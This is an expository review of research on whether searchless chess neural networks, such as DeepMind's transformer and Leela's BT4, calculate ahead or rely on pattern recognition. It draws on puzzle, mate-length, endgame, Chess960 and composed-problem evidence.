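The puzzles have ratings from 399 to 2867, which Lichess derives from how often people solve them. The 270M network's accuracy falls as the ratings rise. Stockfish has the highest accuracy in every difficulty group, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search and then the 270M network. Ruoss and colleagues show these results only as a chart, but Miłosz and colleagues give exact figures for Leela's BT4 network playing from its policy alone. BT4 solved 93.9 percent of 100,000 random puzzles but only 60.0 percent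 of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. The puzzles it solved had an average rating of 1429, and the ones it failed averaged 2190.

These figures are weak evidence about look-ahead, because a short puzzle can be hard for people. A two-move puzzle that starts with a quiet move may have a higher rating than a five-move series of checks.

On the 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's T82 network failed 11.4 percent when its policy chose the moves. It failed 4.1 percent when its value output scored the position after each legal move, and 0.4 percent with 400 MCTS simulations. Evaluating positions one half-move ahead therefore removed almost two-thirds of the policy's failures. In most of the puzzles that the policy failed, the network could identify the right move by evaluating the position that followed it.

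### One blunder per lost game

The 270M network lost to bots mostly through single tactical blunders, and the chess masters gave an example. Playing Black, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop on move 21. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened the third rank for White's queen on f3 to attack it. The exchanges that followed left the network down a bishop for one pawn, and it later lost the game.

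In the refutation, White captures the bishop on the fourth half-move, counting the network's own capture as the first. Searchless networks solve many longer puzzles, so a limit on the length of the lines the network can follow could explain the mistake only if it were very low. The pawn push may have been hard to find because it neither captures anything nor gives check.

Another game, which the network won, fits such a limit better. Again playing Black, the network gave up a rook for a knight on b4 and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish and the masters preferred White. As soon as White recaptured, the network's evaluation reversed and agreed with Stockfish's. Judging from the game record, the network seems to have missed a fork. After Black took back on b4 with a knight, White's queen gave check from a4 while attacking the knight, then captured it on the sixth half-move of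 the line. The network's evaluation was wrong before the line began and right after the first two half-moves. However, a network that relied on patterns might also improve as the fork came closer, because the position would look more like other positions with forks.

These are the masters' impressions of selected games, and Ruoss and colleagues do not report how many losses the masters examined or how long the refutations were. Still, one blunder per loss is about what a low but constant error rate would produce. Lichess puzzles require about 2.3 moves on average, so a puzzle accuracy of 95.4 percent corresponds to about 98 percent per move. In a game with ten positions as demanding as these, the network would make no mistakes in them 82 percent of the time, and usually only one otherwise.

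### Mates in one to five

Forced mates measure the length of a tactical line more cleanly than puzzle ratings do. In a mate in four, the player can deliver checkmate on the fourth move, or seventh half-move, whatever the opponent does. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4's policy on Lichess puzzles with mates in one to five, using 20,000 positions for each length up to four and 5,000 for mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues then tested the same network, using the same collection for mates in one to four. All these mates arose in games between people, unlike composed problems.

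| Mate in | Solved, Lin and colleagues | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | Predicted from 93.7% accuracy on every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% | 72.2% |

The two papers' results are close for mates in four but differ by almost 13 points for mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues kept only the 4,465 puzzles that take exactly five moves, because the Lichess category also includes longer mates. They also accepted any move that preserved the forced mate. Both choices should have made the test easier, so they do not explain their lower score. The papers probably differ in some other detail of scoring, and the figures for mates in five are less certain than the rest.

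### How errors compound

A decline like this does not require any limit on look-ahead, because errors compound over the moves of a solution. If the errors are independent, an accuracy of 93.7 percent per move gives a success rate on mates in four of

0.937⁴ ≈ 0.771

which matches the measured 77 percent. A network that never looked ahead and made the same share of mistakes at every distance from mate would produce this result too.

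The last column of the table applies that calculation to the other lengths, where it fits less well. BT4 does much better on short mates than a constant error rate predicts and, in the data from Miłosz and colleagues, much worse on mates in five. Its accuracy on each move must therefore depend on how far away the mate is.

A rough estimate of that dependence is possible. Once the network has played the first move of a mate in four and the opponent has replied, a mate in three remains. Suppose these remaining positions are as hard as separate mate-in-three puzzles. If A₄ and A₃ are the shares of puzzles solved at the two lengths, and f₄ is the accuracy on the first move of a mate in four, then

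A₄ = f₄ × A₃

With the figures from Miłosz and colleagues, f₄ is 77.2 / 92.6, or 83 percent. The same division gives the other estimates:

| Mate in | First move found, from Lin and colleagues' data | First move found, from Miłosz and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 94% |
| 4 | 87% | 83% |
| 5 | 91% | 75% |

The first move gets harder to find as mates become longer, at least up to mate in four, so compounding errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy on long lines. But even by the lowest estimate, the network finds the first move in three quarters of mates in five.

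Miłosz and colleagues also measured the probability that BT4's policy gives to the whole winning line, which is more informative than whether its top choice is right. The geometric mean falls from 0.92 for mates in one to 0.82, 0.62, 0.34 and 0.16 for mates in two, three, four and five. Dividing the mate-in-five value by the mate-in-four value gives a probability of about 0.47 for the first move of a mate in five. This is far more than an equal share among the legal moves, so the network still has a good deal of information about the right move nine half-moves before mate.

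These estimates depend on the assumption that the later positions of a long mate are neither harder nor easier than ordinary short puzzles. Scoring the first move of each mate separately would avoid this assumption, but neither paper reports those scores.

### Training through self-play without search

If BT4 misses long mates because its 15 layers are too few to follow them, a little more training of the same layers should not help much. The self-play experiment by Miłosz and colleagues tests this, although they designed it to make BT4 stronger without search.

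The network played 1,024 games against itself at once. In each training step it made one move in every game, choosing at random in proportion to its policy's probabilities, with one forward pass to pick the move. The program then compared the value output before and after the move. If v(s) is the expected score of the player to move in position s, and the move leads to position s′, the advantage of the move is

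A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

The first term uses 1 − v(s′) because the opponent is now the player to move. If a sacrifice changes the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, its advantage is +0.4, and training makes that move more likely in similar positions. The run took 2,000 steps and about 2 million moves.

Training of this kind can make a network settle on one move too early. Once a good move's probability is close to zero, the network almost never plays it and can't learn that it was good. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network considered promising:

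β Σ π_base(a) log(π_base(a) / π_new(a))

The sum runs over the legal moves, π_base and π_new are the original and new policies, and β was 0.01 in the main version. A move whose probability falls from 0.3 under the original policy to 0.01 under the new one adds about 1.0 to the sum, while a move that stays at 0.3 adds nothing.

Another adjustment made move selection less random when the value output was confident about the result. In one endgame with a mate in one, the original policy gave the mating move a probability of 69 percent and a useless check 27 percent. With the adjustment, the network played the mate essentially every time, so it wasted less training on games that were already decided.

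| Measure | Original BT4 | After self-play without search |
|---|---|---|
| Mates in four | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| All puzzles | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Puzzles rated 2400 or higher | 60.0% | 62.7% |

The gain on mates in four is well above the margins of error, which are about 0.6 points. It also doesn't depend much on the penalty. Miłosz and colleagues tried eight versions of the training, including two with no penalty, and all of them solved between 79 and 82 percent of mates in four. The version with the highest score, 81.6 percent, was no stronger than the original network in full games. The rating gains were small, at most about 17 points.

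### The right move is usually the second choice

Miłosz and colleagues then examined every mistake the original BT4 network made in the 100,000-puzzle suite. The solutions contain 231,739 moves, and BT4 got 6,840 of them wrong. It failed about 6,150 puzzles, so a typical failed puzzle contained one mistake, much like the 270M network's lost games.

In 71 percent of the 6,840 mistakes, the right move was the network's second choice. The policy gave the right move a probability below 5 percent in only 390 cases. Self-play training corrected 29 percent of the mistakes where the right move had ranked second, 11 percent where it had ranked third, and none of the 186 where it had ranked sixth or lower. In the mistakes that training corrected, the original network had typically rated its own move only 6.5 percentage points more probable than the right one, compared with 24 points in the mistakes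 that remained. After training, the network solved 1,405 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 383 it had previously solved.

The training therefore mostly changed the order of moves that were already near the top, and probably did not teach BT4 to follow longer lines. Miłosz and colleagues relate this to separate evidence that Leela's networks sometimes identify a winning move in their middle layers and then override it. In one of their examples, the policy ranked a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three moves third. The value output scored the position after the sacrifice at 100 percent, compared with at most 62 percent for the other moves they show.

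The near misses count against the idea that most failures occur because the network cannot calculate the winning line. If that were so, it should often have ranked the right move far down the list. However, the near misses do not prove that the network looked ahead to the win. Many puzzle solutions begin with a check, a capture or a sacrifice next to the enemy king, and a network that relied on patterns could rank such moves highly without representing what follows.

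### Training on puzzles alone

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of BT4 on puzzles alone, using the same number of steps and none of the test puzzles. This copy solved 96.8 percent of all puzzles and 68.0 percent of those rated 2400 or higher, failing only about half as many puzzles as the original. However, it lost 258 rating points, and in 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

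Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection rather than from the network's own games. Since every puzzle contains a winning tactic, the network may also have learned to favour sacrifices and other forcing moves, which are often disastrous outside puzzles.

The new copy scores higher on puzzles with the same 15 layers as the original, so about half of the original's failures can't have been due to a hard limit set by the number of layers. Either the network had some unused ability to look ahead, or it could solve the puzzles by using better patterns and sacrificing more readily. The poor results in full games make the second explanation more likely for at least part of the gain.

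### Which pattern the data show

If a network followed every line for a fixed number of half-moves, its accuracy on the first move should stay high up to that length and then drop sharply. If it relied on familiar motifs, it should solve long combinations of a common type more often than short ones of a rare type. A smooth decline in accuracy as lines get longer would fit several explanations, including look-ahead that becomes less reliable with each half-move and patterns that become rarer as mates get longer.

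Accuracy declines smoothly as mates get longer, and more steeply than a constant error rate would produce. The largest drop in estimated first-move accuracy, between mates in three and mates in four, is about 10 points in one dataset and 5 in the other. This rules out a sharp limit within five moves that is the same for every position, but not one that varies between positions. For example, a network might follow nine half-moves when every reply is forced and only three when the opponent has several good defences. Averaging over thousands of puzzles would turn these different limits into a smooth curve.

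Some failures have nothing to do with the length of the line. Lin and colleagues analysed a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 29 percent and a pawn capture 36 percent. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 92 percent.

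Evidence on familiar motifs also comes from searchless image-generating networks, which Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues trained on up to three million Lichess puzzles to mark the best move on a picture of the board (*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, 2026). The researchers scored single moves, so errors could not compound. Accuracy was lower when Stockfish had to look beyond its immediate choice to find the answer, but it did not keep falling as the required search depth rose from 2 to 30. Much of the drop was associated with the puzzles' difficulty ratings. This is further evidence against a fixed limit on depth, although these networks may work quite differently from BT4.

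Similarity to the training positions had a moderate effect on accuracy. When a test position differed from its nearest training position on at most four squares, the image network found the best move 62 percent of the time. When 13 to 16 squares differed, it still found the best move 50 percent of the time, while copying the move from the nearest training position worked only 9 percent of the time. Because this comparison counts differences across the whole board, a distant position may still contain a very common mating pattern.

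Razlighi and colleagues also moved or removed a single piece in each test puzzle. When the original best move was still best, the network kept its choice 82 percent of the time. When another move had become clearly best, the network found it 40 percent of the time and kept its original choice 35 percent of the time. The network was therefore responding to details that decide whether a tactic works, though not reliably.

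## Endgames, repetitions and unfinished wins

The DeepMind network sometimes fails to finish a game it has already won, and it can drift into a draw by repeating positions. Both problems come largely from information missing from its training labels and its input, and have little to do with how far it looks ahead.

### Mates that look alike

Ruoss and colleagues show a position from a game between their 9M network, playing White, and a person rated 2145. A knight check on h6 would have forced mate in three moves. The network instead played a knight check on d6, which forces mate in five.

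Both moves have the same label, 100 percent, like every forced mate that Stockfish found. The top value bin, which starts at 99.2 percent, or an advantage of about 13 pawns, also holds moves that win without a forced mate. Training did not teach the network to rank one of these moves above another, so small errors in its predictions determine which one it plays.

Choosing the slower mate once does no harm, but the network evaluates each position afresh and may next choose the first move of a different mate. The distance to mate can fall from five moves to four and then rise to six while the game remains won. Each extra move is another chance to make a real mistake. A network that makes a mistake that gives up the win on 1 percent of its moves would still be winning after five moves 95 percent of the time, but after 50 moves only about 60 percent.

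Lack of memory only partly explains the unfinished wins. A player without memory can carry out a long plan if the next step always has the highest score. Training labels that decreased with distance to mate would have this effect, because a mate in three would score higher than a mate in five.

The labels may also lower the network's puzzle accuracy. A solution has to match the published moves, so the network fails a puzzle if it starts a slower mate than the one given.

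### Repeated positions

The network's input leaves out earlier positions, so the network can't detect an approaching draw by threefold repetition. The researchers removed duplicate positions before labelling, so the labels also can't depend on whether a position had already occurred in a particular game.

Stockfish detects repetitions that lie ahead in its own search. If a move allows the opponent to give check forever, the move's label should be close to 50 percent, and the network can learn from that. But the network cannot detect whether a position has already occurred twice. When a rook ahead, it could play a move it scores at 95 percent and draw the game by threefold repetition.

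To reduce such draws, the program scores any move that would complete a threefold repetition at 50 percent. If the network gives a rook move 85 percent and a king move 70 percent, but the rook move would repeat the position for the third time, the program plays the king move. If every other move scored below 50 percent, it would play the rook move and take the draw.

This check covers only the program's own next move. If the king move lets the opponent complete a repetition on the next move, the check doesn't detect it. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

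### Help from Stockfish

The second workaround deals with unfinished wins. When the network scores its top five moves above 99 percent, the program uses Stockfish to check that all five are winning. If they are, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest.

An explicit search therefore chooses the moves in this phase, so the claim of play without search does not apply to it. The claim still holds for the rest of the game, because Stockfish is not used until the network rates five moves as nearly certain wins, which corresponds to an advantage of at least 12 pawns. The repetition check is a much smaller exception, since it only applies a rule of the game.

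Ruoss and colleagues do not report how often Stockfish chose a move, or what the ratings would have been without it. As a rough estimate, suppose the network scores 90 percent against its opponents, and that without Stockfish 3 wins in every 100 games would become draws. Its score would fall to 88.5 percent, which would lower its rating by about 27 points. Stockfish's help probably matters less against people, who tend to resign lost games, than against bots, so without it the gap between the network's two Lichess ratings would probably have been even wider.

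### Separating these faults from a lack of look-ahead

Retraining the network on distance to mate would show how much of the problem comes from the labels. Mates in one, two, three and so on could each have their own bin, based on the distances Stockfish reports. If the retrained network finished its games without help, the old labels were the problem. If it still confused mates in three with mates in five, the limit would be in the network, which might look ahead too little or lack the right patterns. The new labels would need care, because a 50-millisecond search often finds a mate that isn't the shortest.

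Success in this test would not prove that the network looks ahead. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of several game-playing networks, with no training. On two chess endgames, these networks succeeded at a one-move tactic 84.9 and 100 percent of the time, but in full play only 0.57 and 9.13 percent of the time. Another network, which stored an entry for every position as a tablebase does, was exact in both endgames without look-ahead.

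Leela's BT4 network helps separate the causes because its input includes earlier positions and marks repetitions. Missing history therefore can't explain the mates it misses. Its value output has a version of the label problem, though, because it was trained to predict the result of the game and not how quickly the win comes. When BT4 misses a mate in five, it may have played another winning move.

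Data from Miłosz and colleagues suggest that BT4 usually fails puzzles because it underestimates a winning position, rather than because it rates several moves as winning and picks the wrong one. In positions where BT4 originally chose a wrong move but chose the right one after self-play training, the original network's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing had a median of only 0.02, or about level. In positions that it still got wrong after training, the median was 0.18, which is also far from a certain win.

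Testing the effect of history would require giving the network the earlier positions and having Stockfish take them into account when it scores each move for the labels. The most informative test positions would have a tempting move that lets the opponent complete a repetition with the reply. A network could avoid repeating a position itself by comparing the new position with earlier ones, but in these positions it would also have to consider the opponent's reply.

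Adding game history would probably make little difference to overall strength. Monroe and colleagues gave their network repetition marks, castling rights and the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, but initial experiments showed no effect on performance.

### Tests against endgame tablebases

With endgame tablebases, researchers can count a network's mistakes without relying on another engine's judgement. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested two older Leela networks on all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Across the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million positions, the overall error rates were:

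| Network | Policy alone | With 400 MCTS simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, from early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak one did with it. Search still removed 98.5 percent of the strong network's mistakes, reducing them from 47,581 to 714.

Search can make a decision worse. In one position, the strong network's policy chose a winning pawn move, but the value output overrated a king move that only draws, so the search switched to that move. It took about 2,700 simulations for the search to return to the pawn move.

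The kinds of mistakes are more informative about look-ahead than the number of mistakes. Haque and colleagues sorted positions with a queen against a rook by the number of half-moves to mate. For drawn positions, they used the longest mate that a losing move would allow. With search, the strong network made mistakes only when the mate was far away. Its policy alone also made mistakes when the mate was close, and tended to do worse at distances with fewer positions.

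This is some evidence for pattern recognition, because a network that reliably looked a few moves ahead should get the short wins right even in rare kinds of position, as the search does. But the number of positions in a tablebase is only a rough guide to what the network was trained on, and Haque and colleagues left an analysis of the training games for later. They also tested an older type of network, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

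*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the tests to a later version of Leela and to some five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32 percent of won positions and 1.07 percent of drawn ones. It missed the win in 173 of 18,081 positions with a queen against a bare king, an endgame where the earlier study's strong network made no mistakes. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850 to make them comparable, so the difference doesn't mean Leela's networks got worse.

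The length of the win does not easily explain some of the mistakes. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, Leela's policy threw away 1.14 percent of its wins, almost the same as the 1.17 percent it threw away with just a rook against a pawn, a much harder endgame. In about half of the mistakes with the queen and rook, White was already attacking the pawn. Such one-sided positions may be rare in the training games, which would make them unfamiliar even though they are easy.

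Both studies accept any move that keeps the win, so they can't detect the DeepMind network's main problem, which is failing to make progress in won positions. A network could move its queen back and forth, and nearly every move would count as correct. Haque and colleagues don't establish how often Leela turns a win into a draw this way under the fifty-move rule. Some versions of Leela, unlike DeepMind's network, have an extra output that predicts how many half-moves remain in the game, which makes it possible to choose the faster of two wins.

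### A fortress that Stockfish misjudged

A searchless network can also evaluate an endgame more accurately than a deep search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, playing with search, saved a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break down. They tested their largest Chessformer, without search, on a position from this game. The model assigned a probability of 92.8 percent to the only drawing move, king to g7. Its value output gave a 76.3 percent chance of a draw and a 21.5 percent chance of a loss.

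In one fortress position, Stockfish rated its advantage at seven pawns after examining 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. A search can keep finding moves that preserve an advantage without reaching a position that shows the advantage can't be turned into a win. The network could instead detect from the arrangement of the pieces that neither side can make progress. This is a single position chosen by the network's developers, so it doesn't show how often such a network evaluates fortresses correctly.

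DeepMind's training method would make it difficult for the network to learn to recognise a fortress. If Stockfish gave the stronger side a seven-pawn advantage in such a position, the labelling formula would convert that to a 93 percent chance of winning, and the network would learn to repeat the mistake. Chessformer's value output learned from game results, in which a successful fortress counts as a draw.

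### The DeepMind network's own endgames

There is little direct evidence of how well the DeepMind network plays endgames. No one appears to have published a tablebase test of it, although its weights are public. A useful test would have the network play won positions to the end without Stockfish's help, and would record whether it kept the win and whether it got closer to mate.

One example in the paper is a 134-move draw between the 270M network and a person. Judging from the masters' comments, the network had Black. It defended with a rook against a bishop and knight for more than 80 moves, until White lost the knight. That left a rook against a bishop, which is normally a draw, though only the side with the rook has real winning chances. Four moves later, the network put its rook where White's king could take it for nothing, which ended the game immediately. If the network scored every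 move at about 50 percent, giving away the rook would have scored as well as playing on.

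## Positions unlike the training games

A network that plans should handle new kinds of position better than one that has stored patterns. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) uses this ability as one of its signs of planning that researchers can observe without examining a network's internals.

New positions are a mild test of a network when they resemble the ones it trained on. Guez and colleagues trained networks on randomly generated levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their best network solved 99 percent of the test levels, but an ordinary convolutional network also solved 92 percent. DeepMind's chess network likewise handles most new positions from ordinary games well, so a stricter test requires positions unlike those in the training games.

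### Fischer random chess

In Fischer random chess, or Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. Black's pieces mirror White's, each player's bishops stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king stands between the rooks. According to Lichess' *Chess960*, everything except castling works as in standard chess. Memorised openings are of little use, but an engine that searches can play much as usual.

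Ruoss and colleagues had their 9M network play Chess960 against bots on Lichess. It reached a rating of 1539, compared with 2054 in standard chess. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player with the lower rating would score about 5 percent against one with the higher. The researchers concluded that the change from standard chess was too great for their models to handle.

Ruoss and colleagues tested only their smallest network in Chess960, and they report neither the number of games nor a margin of error. Their 270M network might adapt better. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the 270M network drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, but they cite Ruoss and colleagues, who did not test that network in Chess960.

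Lomasov and colleagues studied the 270M network's activations rather than its playing strength. They trained probes on standard positions to detect six strategic ideas, such as a knight outpost (an advanced square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away). They then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. Their best method's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent, and they conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns.

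This conclusion is too strong. The probes were trained on standard positions, so they could do worse on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games. The declines were also modest, ranging from about 1 to 12 percentage points across all the ideas and methods, although the paper's summary gives 10 to 20 percent.

### Castling as a confound

Some of the 9M network's drop could come from how programs write castling. In standard chess, White's kingside castling is e1g1, a king move of two squares. Chess960 mode writes castling as a king move to the rook's square, such as e1h1, according to the *Core* documentation for python-chess, a common programming library.

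DeepMind's network has a token for e1h1 because a rook or queen can make that move. But the training data never paired this token with a white king on e1 and a white rook on h1, since no piece can capture its own side's rook. The network would have no sound basis for scoring it as castling, so the program might castle at a bad moment or not castle at all. The position's castling field could also mislead the network. By default, python-chess still fills it with the letters KQkq, which in training always meant that the kings were on their usual squares and the rooks were in the corners.

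Whether this happened depends on the code that connected the network to Lichess, and Ruoss and colleagues do not discuss castling. Leela's developers did have to make changes for Fischer random chess. Lc0 (2019) added an option for the variant's castling rules and support for network files compatible with the variant.

A player castles at most once per game, so poor castling decisions alone seem unlikely to account for the 515-point drop. Researchers could remove the confound by having the network play both kinds of chess without castling.

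### Positions withheld from training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters on ChessBench to copy Stockfish's preferred move. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, because a player has either more pieces of one type than usual, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions made up 0.43 percent of the data.

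The network chooses a move in one forward pass, and no program filters out illegal moves. It is a much weaker player than DeepMind's 270M network, with a Lichess blitz rating of 1493, mostly from games against bots. Mészáros and colleagues tested single moves on about 1,000 positions of each kind:

| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
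| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the withheld kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Random knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzles give the clearest comparison, because each usually has only one good move. The network found the first move almost as often in the kinds of position withheld from training as in ordinary ones. It completely solved 54.7 percent of the puzzles with withheld kinds of position and 58.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles. Both differences are within the margin of error, about four points. The network could therefore find tactics with sets of pieces that were absent from its training. But an extra queen moves like the first one, and the tactic may still follow a familiar pattern.

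All four illegal moves in these puzzles involved a pinned piece. In one, the network moved its queen to g2, which would have been checkmate had it not exposed the network's own king to White's queen. Looking one reply ahead would have revealed the problem. Such errors were rare, with only four among the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece.

The low agreement in the other sets is harder to interpret. A player with three queens usually has many winning moves, and Stockfish's choice among them can be nearly arbitrary. This problem is worst in the last set, where White has 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone king. Choosing at random among 50 legal moves would also give 2 percent agreement. Mészáros and colleagues interpret this result as a failure to adapt, which may be right, but counting how often the network found the fastest mate would be a better test.

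In the Chess960 starting positions, the network seems to have carried over opening moves from standard chess. It pushed the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72 percent of them, whereas Stockfish did so in 28 percent. Always pushing the d-pawn two squares would have matched Stockfish's choice 16 percent of the time, not far below the network's 22.7 percent.

### Full games against engines that search

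Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Each pair played 100 games.

| Game | Network's score | Place among six players | Rating relative to the level 2 engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 61% | 3rd | +115 |
| Chess960 | 36% | 5th | −124 |
| Horde | 15% | 6th | −360 |

Relative to the level 2 engine, the network was 239 points weaker in Chess960 than in standard chess. Castling probably explains little of this difference, because Stockfish at full strength made the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, and many players have castled by then. Those moves should also have brought the pieces closer to their usual places, so the network was weaker even though it didn't have to play the least familiar part of the game.

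Horde changes the goal as well as the position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which knows the rules of chess variants. The network won 76 of its 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but that does not fit the results against each opponent or the overall score.)

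The chess variant Horde is a poor test of whether the network searches internally. Programmers can give Fairy-Stockfish the variant's goal, but the network's input cannot encode it. Even a network that searched well would evaluate the positions at the end of each line as if it were playing ordinary chess.

On Lichess, the gap between standard chess and Chess960 seems to disappear. The network was rated 1550 in standard bullet, which is faster than blitz, and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they lose strength in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

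The network's bullet and Chess960 results are hard to compare because its opponents were so different. Its bullet opponents had an average rating of 1572 and were human in 14 percent of games, while its Chess960 opponents averaged 2041 and were human in 57 percent. The network lost 35 percent of its bullet games and 63 percent of its Chess960 games. The tournament gives a better measure of the lost strength because the same engines played both kinds of chess.

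### Composed chess problems

Chess problems are positions that people compose as puzzles, often with a surprising first move. They tend to look quite unlike positions from games. The LessWrong user p.b. tested Leela's network on them in a reply to Jenner and colleagues' work on look-ahead.

The problems came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left of the 193,704 collected. White moves first and wins in all the remaining problems. In many, White has an overwhelming advantage and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's network was never trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

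The network's policy found the first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. This is impressive for a single forward pass, but p.b. argued that the details suggest pattern recognition.

In composed problems, the network found the first move more often in longer mates than in short ones, although a player who calculates until reaching mate should find longer mates harder. Its results on mates from real games showed the opposite pattern. The explanation p.b. offered is that composers of short problems have few later moves to make interesting, so they put more of the surprise into the first. An unnatural first move would be hard for a network that relies on what usually works.

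The network's estimate of White's chances is more direct evidence of whether it had found the forced mate, since a player who finds one becomes confident of winning. The estimate was about 40 percent in problems where the policy chose the right move and about 30 percent where it chose a wrong one. In the solved problems, it stayed near 40 percent regardless of the mate's length. It also followed the material count, falling to zero on average when White was too far behind, even though the policy had found the first move of a forced win.

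These estimates make it unlikely that the network usually found the win. They are not conclusive, because the policy and value outputs can differ, as they did for the queen sacrifice that the policy ranked only third. In the composed problems, the policy's choice of move might sometimes reflect a line that the value output does not.

### The multi-move pattern hypothesis

In the comments on a post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, p.b. had already offered an explanation for such results, suggesting that networks learn to recognise patterns that span several moves. The puzzle in which White plays a knight to g6 and then mates with a rook on h4 shows how this could work.

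The network might first learn that knight to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It then gradually learns the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 to block the check, or a black knight on g2 can capture a rook on h4.

A network like this needs information about whether the rook can safely use h4. Disrupting its information about that square would therefore affect its choice of the knight move, just as it would in a network that looks ahead, so p.b. argued that the interventions by Jenner and colleagues cannot distinguish the two kinds of network.

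Positions that combine familiar elements in new ways could distinguish them. Suppose no training position contained a piece able to block the rook's check. The network might still represent that the bishop can move from d2 to h6, but nothing in training would have taught it to connect this with the knight move. A network that looked ahead would follow the line to the rook's check, find the block and reject the knight move.

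Jenner replied that there is no clear boundary between the two. A network could learn about the bishop's block for a rook on h4 alone, for any rook on the h-file, or for all mates by a rook. It could even learn a rule that also covers attacks on a trapped queen. He placed Leela's network somewhere in the middle of this range, partly because some of its attention heads seem to help it consider future moves in many positions.

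p.b. did not think breadth was the issue. Looking ahead lets a player be almost certain about a mate of a kind they have never seen. Long combinations are nearly always new, because the number of possible ones grows so quickly with length. The composed problems seem to fit this view. The network may have recognised several tactical ideas that could work together without determining whether they did.

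### Jenner's reply to the analysis

Jenner suspected that the composed problems were too hard to be representative. He thought the network did not really understand many of them and found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. Its estimated chance of winning would then stay low even if it calculates well in easier positions.

His team had tried to exclude such guesses by discarding every puzzle in which a much weaker network also found the first move. If Leela's network solves one of the remaining puzzles, it is more likely to have noticed the tactic. p.b. had thought of the same filter and expected critics to object that it selects positions that transformers are bad at.

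A lucky guess in Jenner's sense also comes from pattern recognition, because the network picks a move that looks natural without calculating why it wins. Both explanations therefore imply that the network did little successful calculation on these problems. The disagreement is about whether the same is true in positions the network is able to solve. Repeating the analysis on puzzles from ordinary games would help settle this, and p.b. had collected a set from Lichess but had not yet tested it.

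Jenner and p.b. agreed in part, with p.b. acknowledging that the results also fit a mixture in which the network relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, since his team had tested a narrow selection of puzzles. He also expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he disagreed with p.b.'s claim that the results rule out a substantial role for deliberate calculation, and the difficulty of the problems supports him on that point.

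### Helpmates and a withheld tactic

As a further test, p.b. proposed training Leela's network on helpmates, in which both players cooperate to get one side's king checkmated. A network with a general procedure for following lines of play could reuse it, changing mainly how it chooses the defender's moves. Patterns for forcing mate against resistance would be much less useful, so a network that relied on them should learn the new task more slowly.

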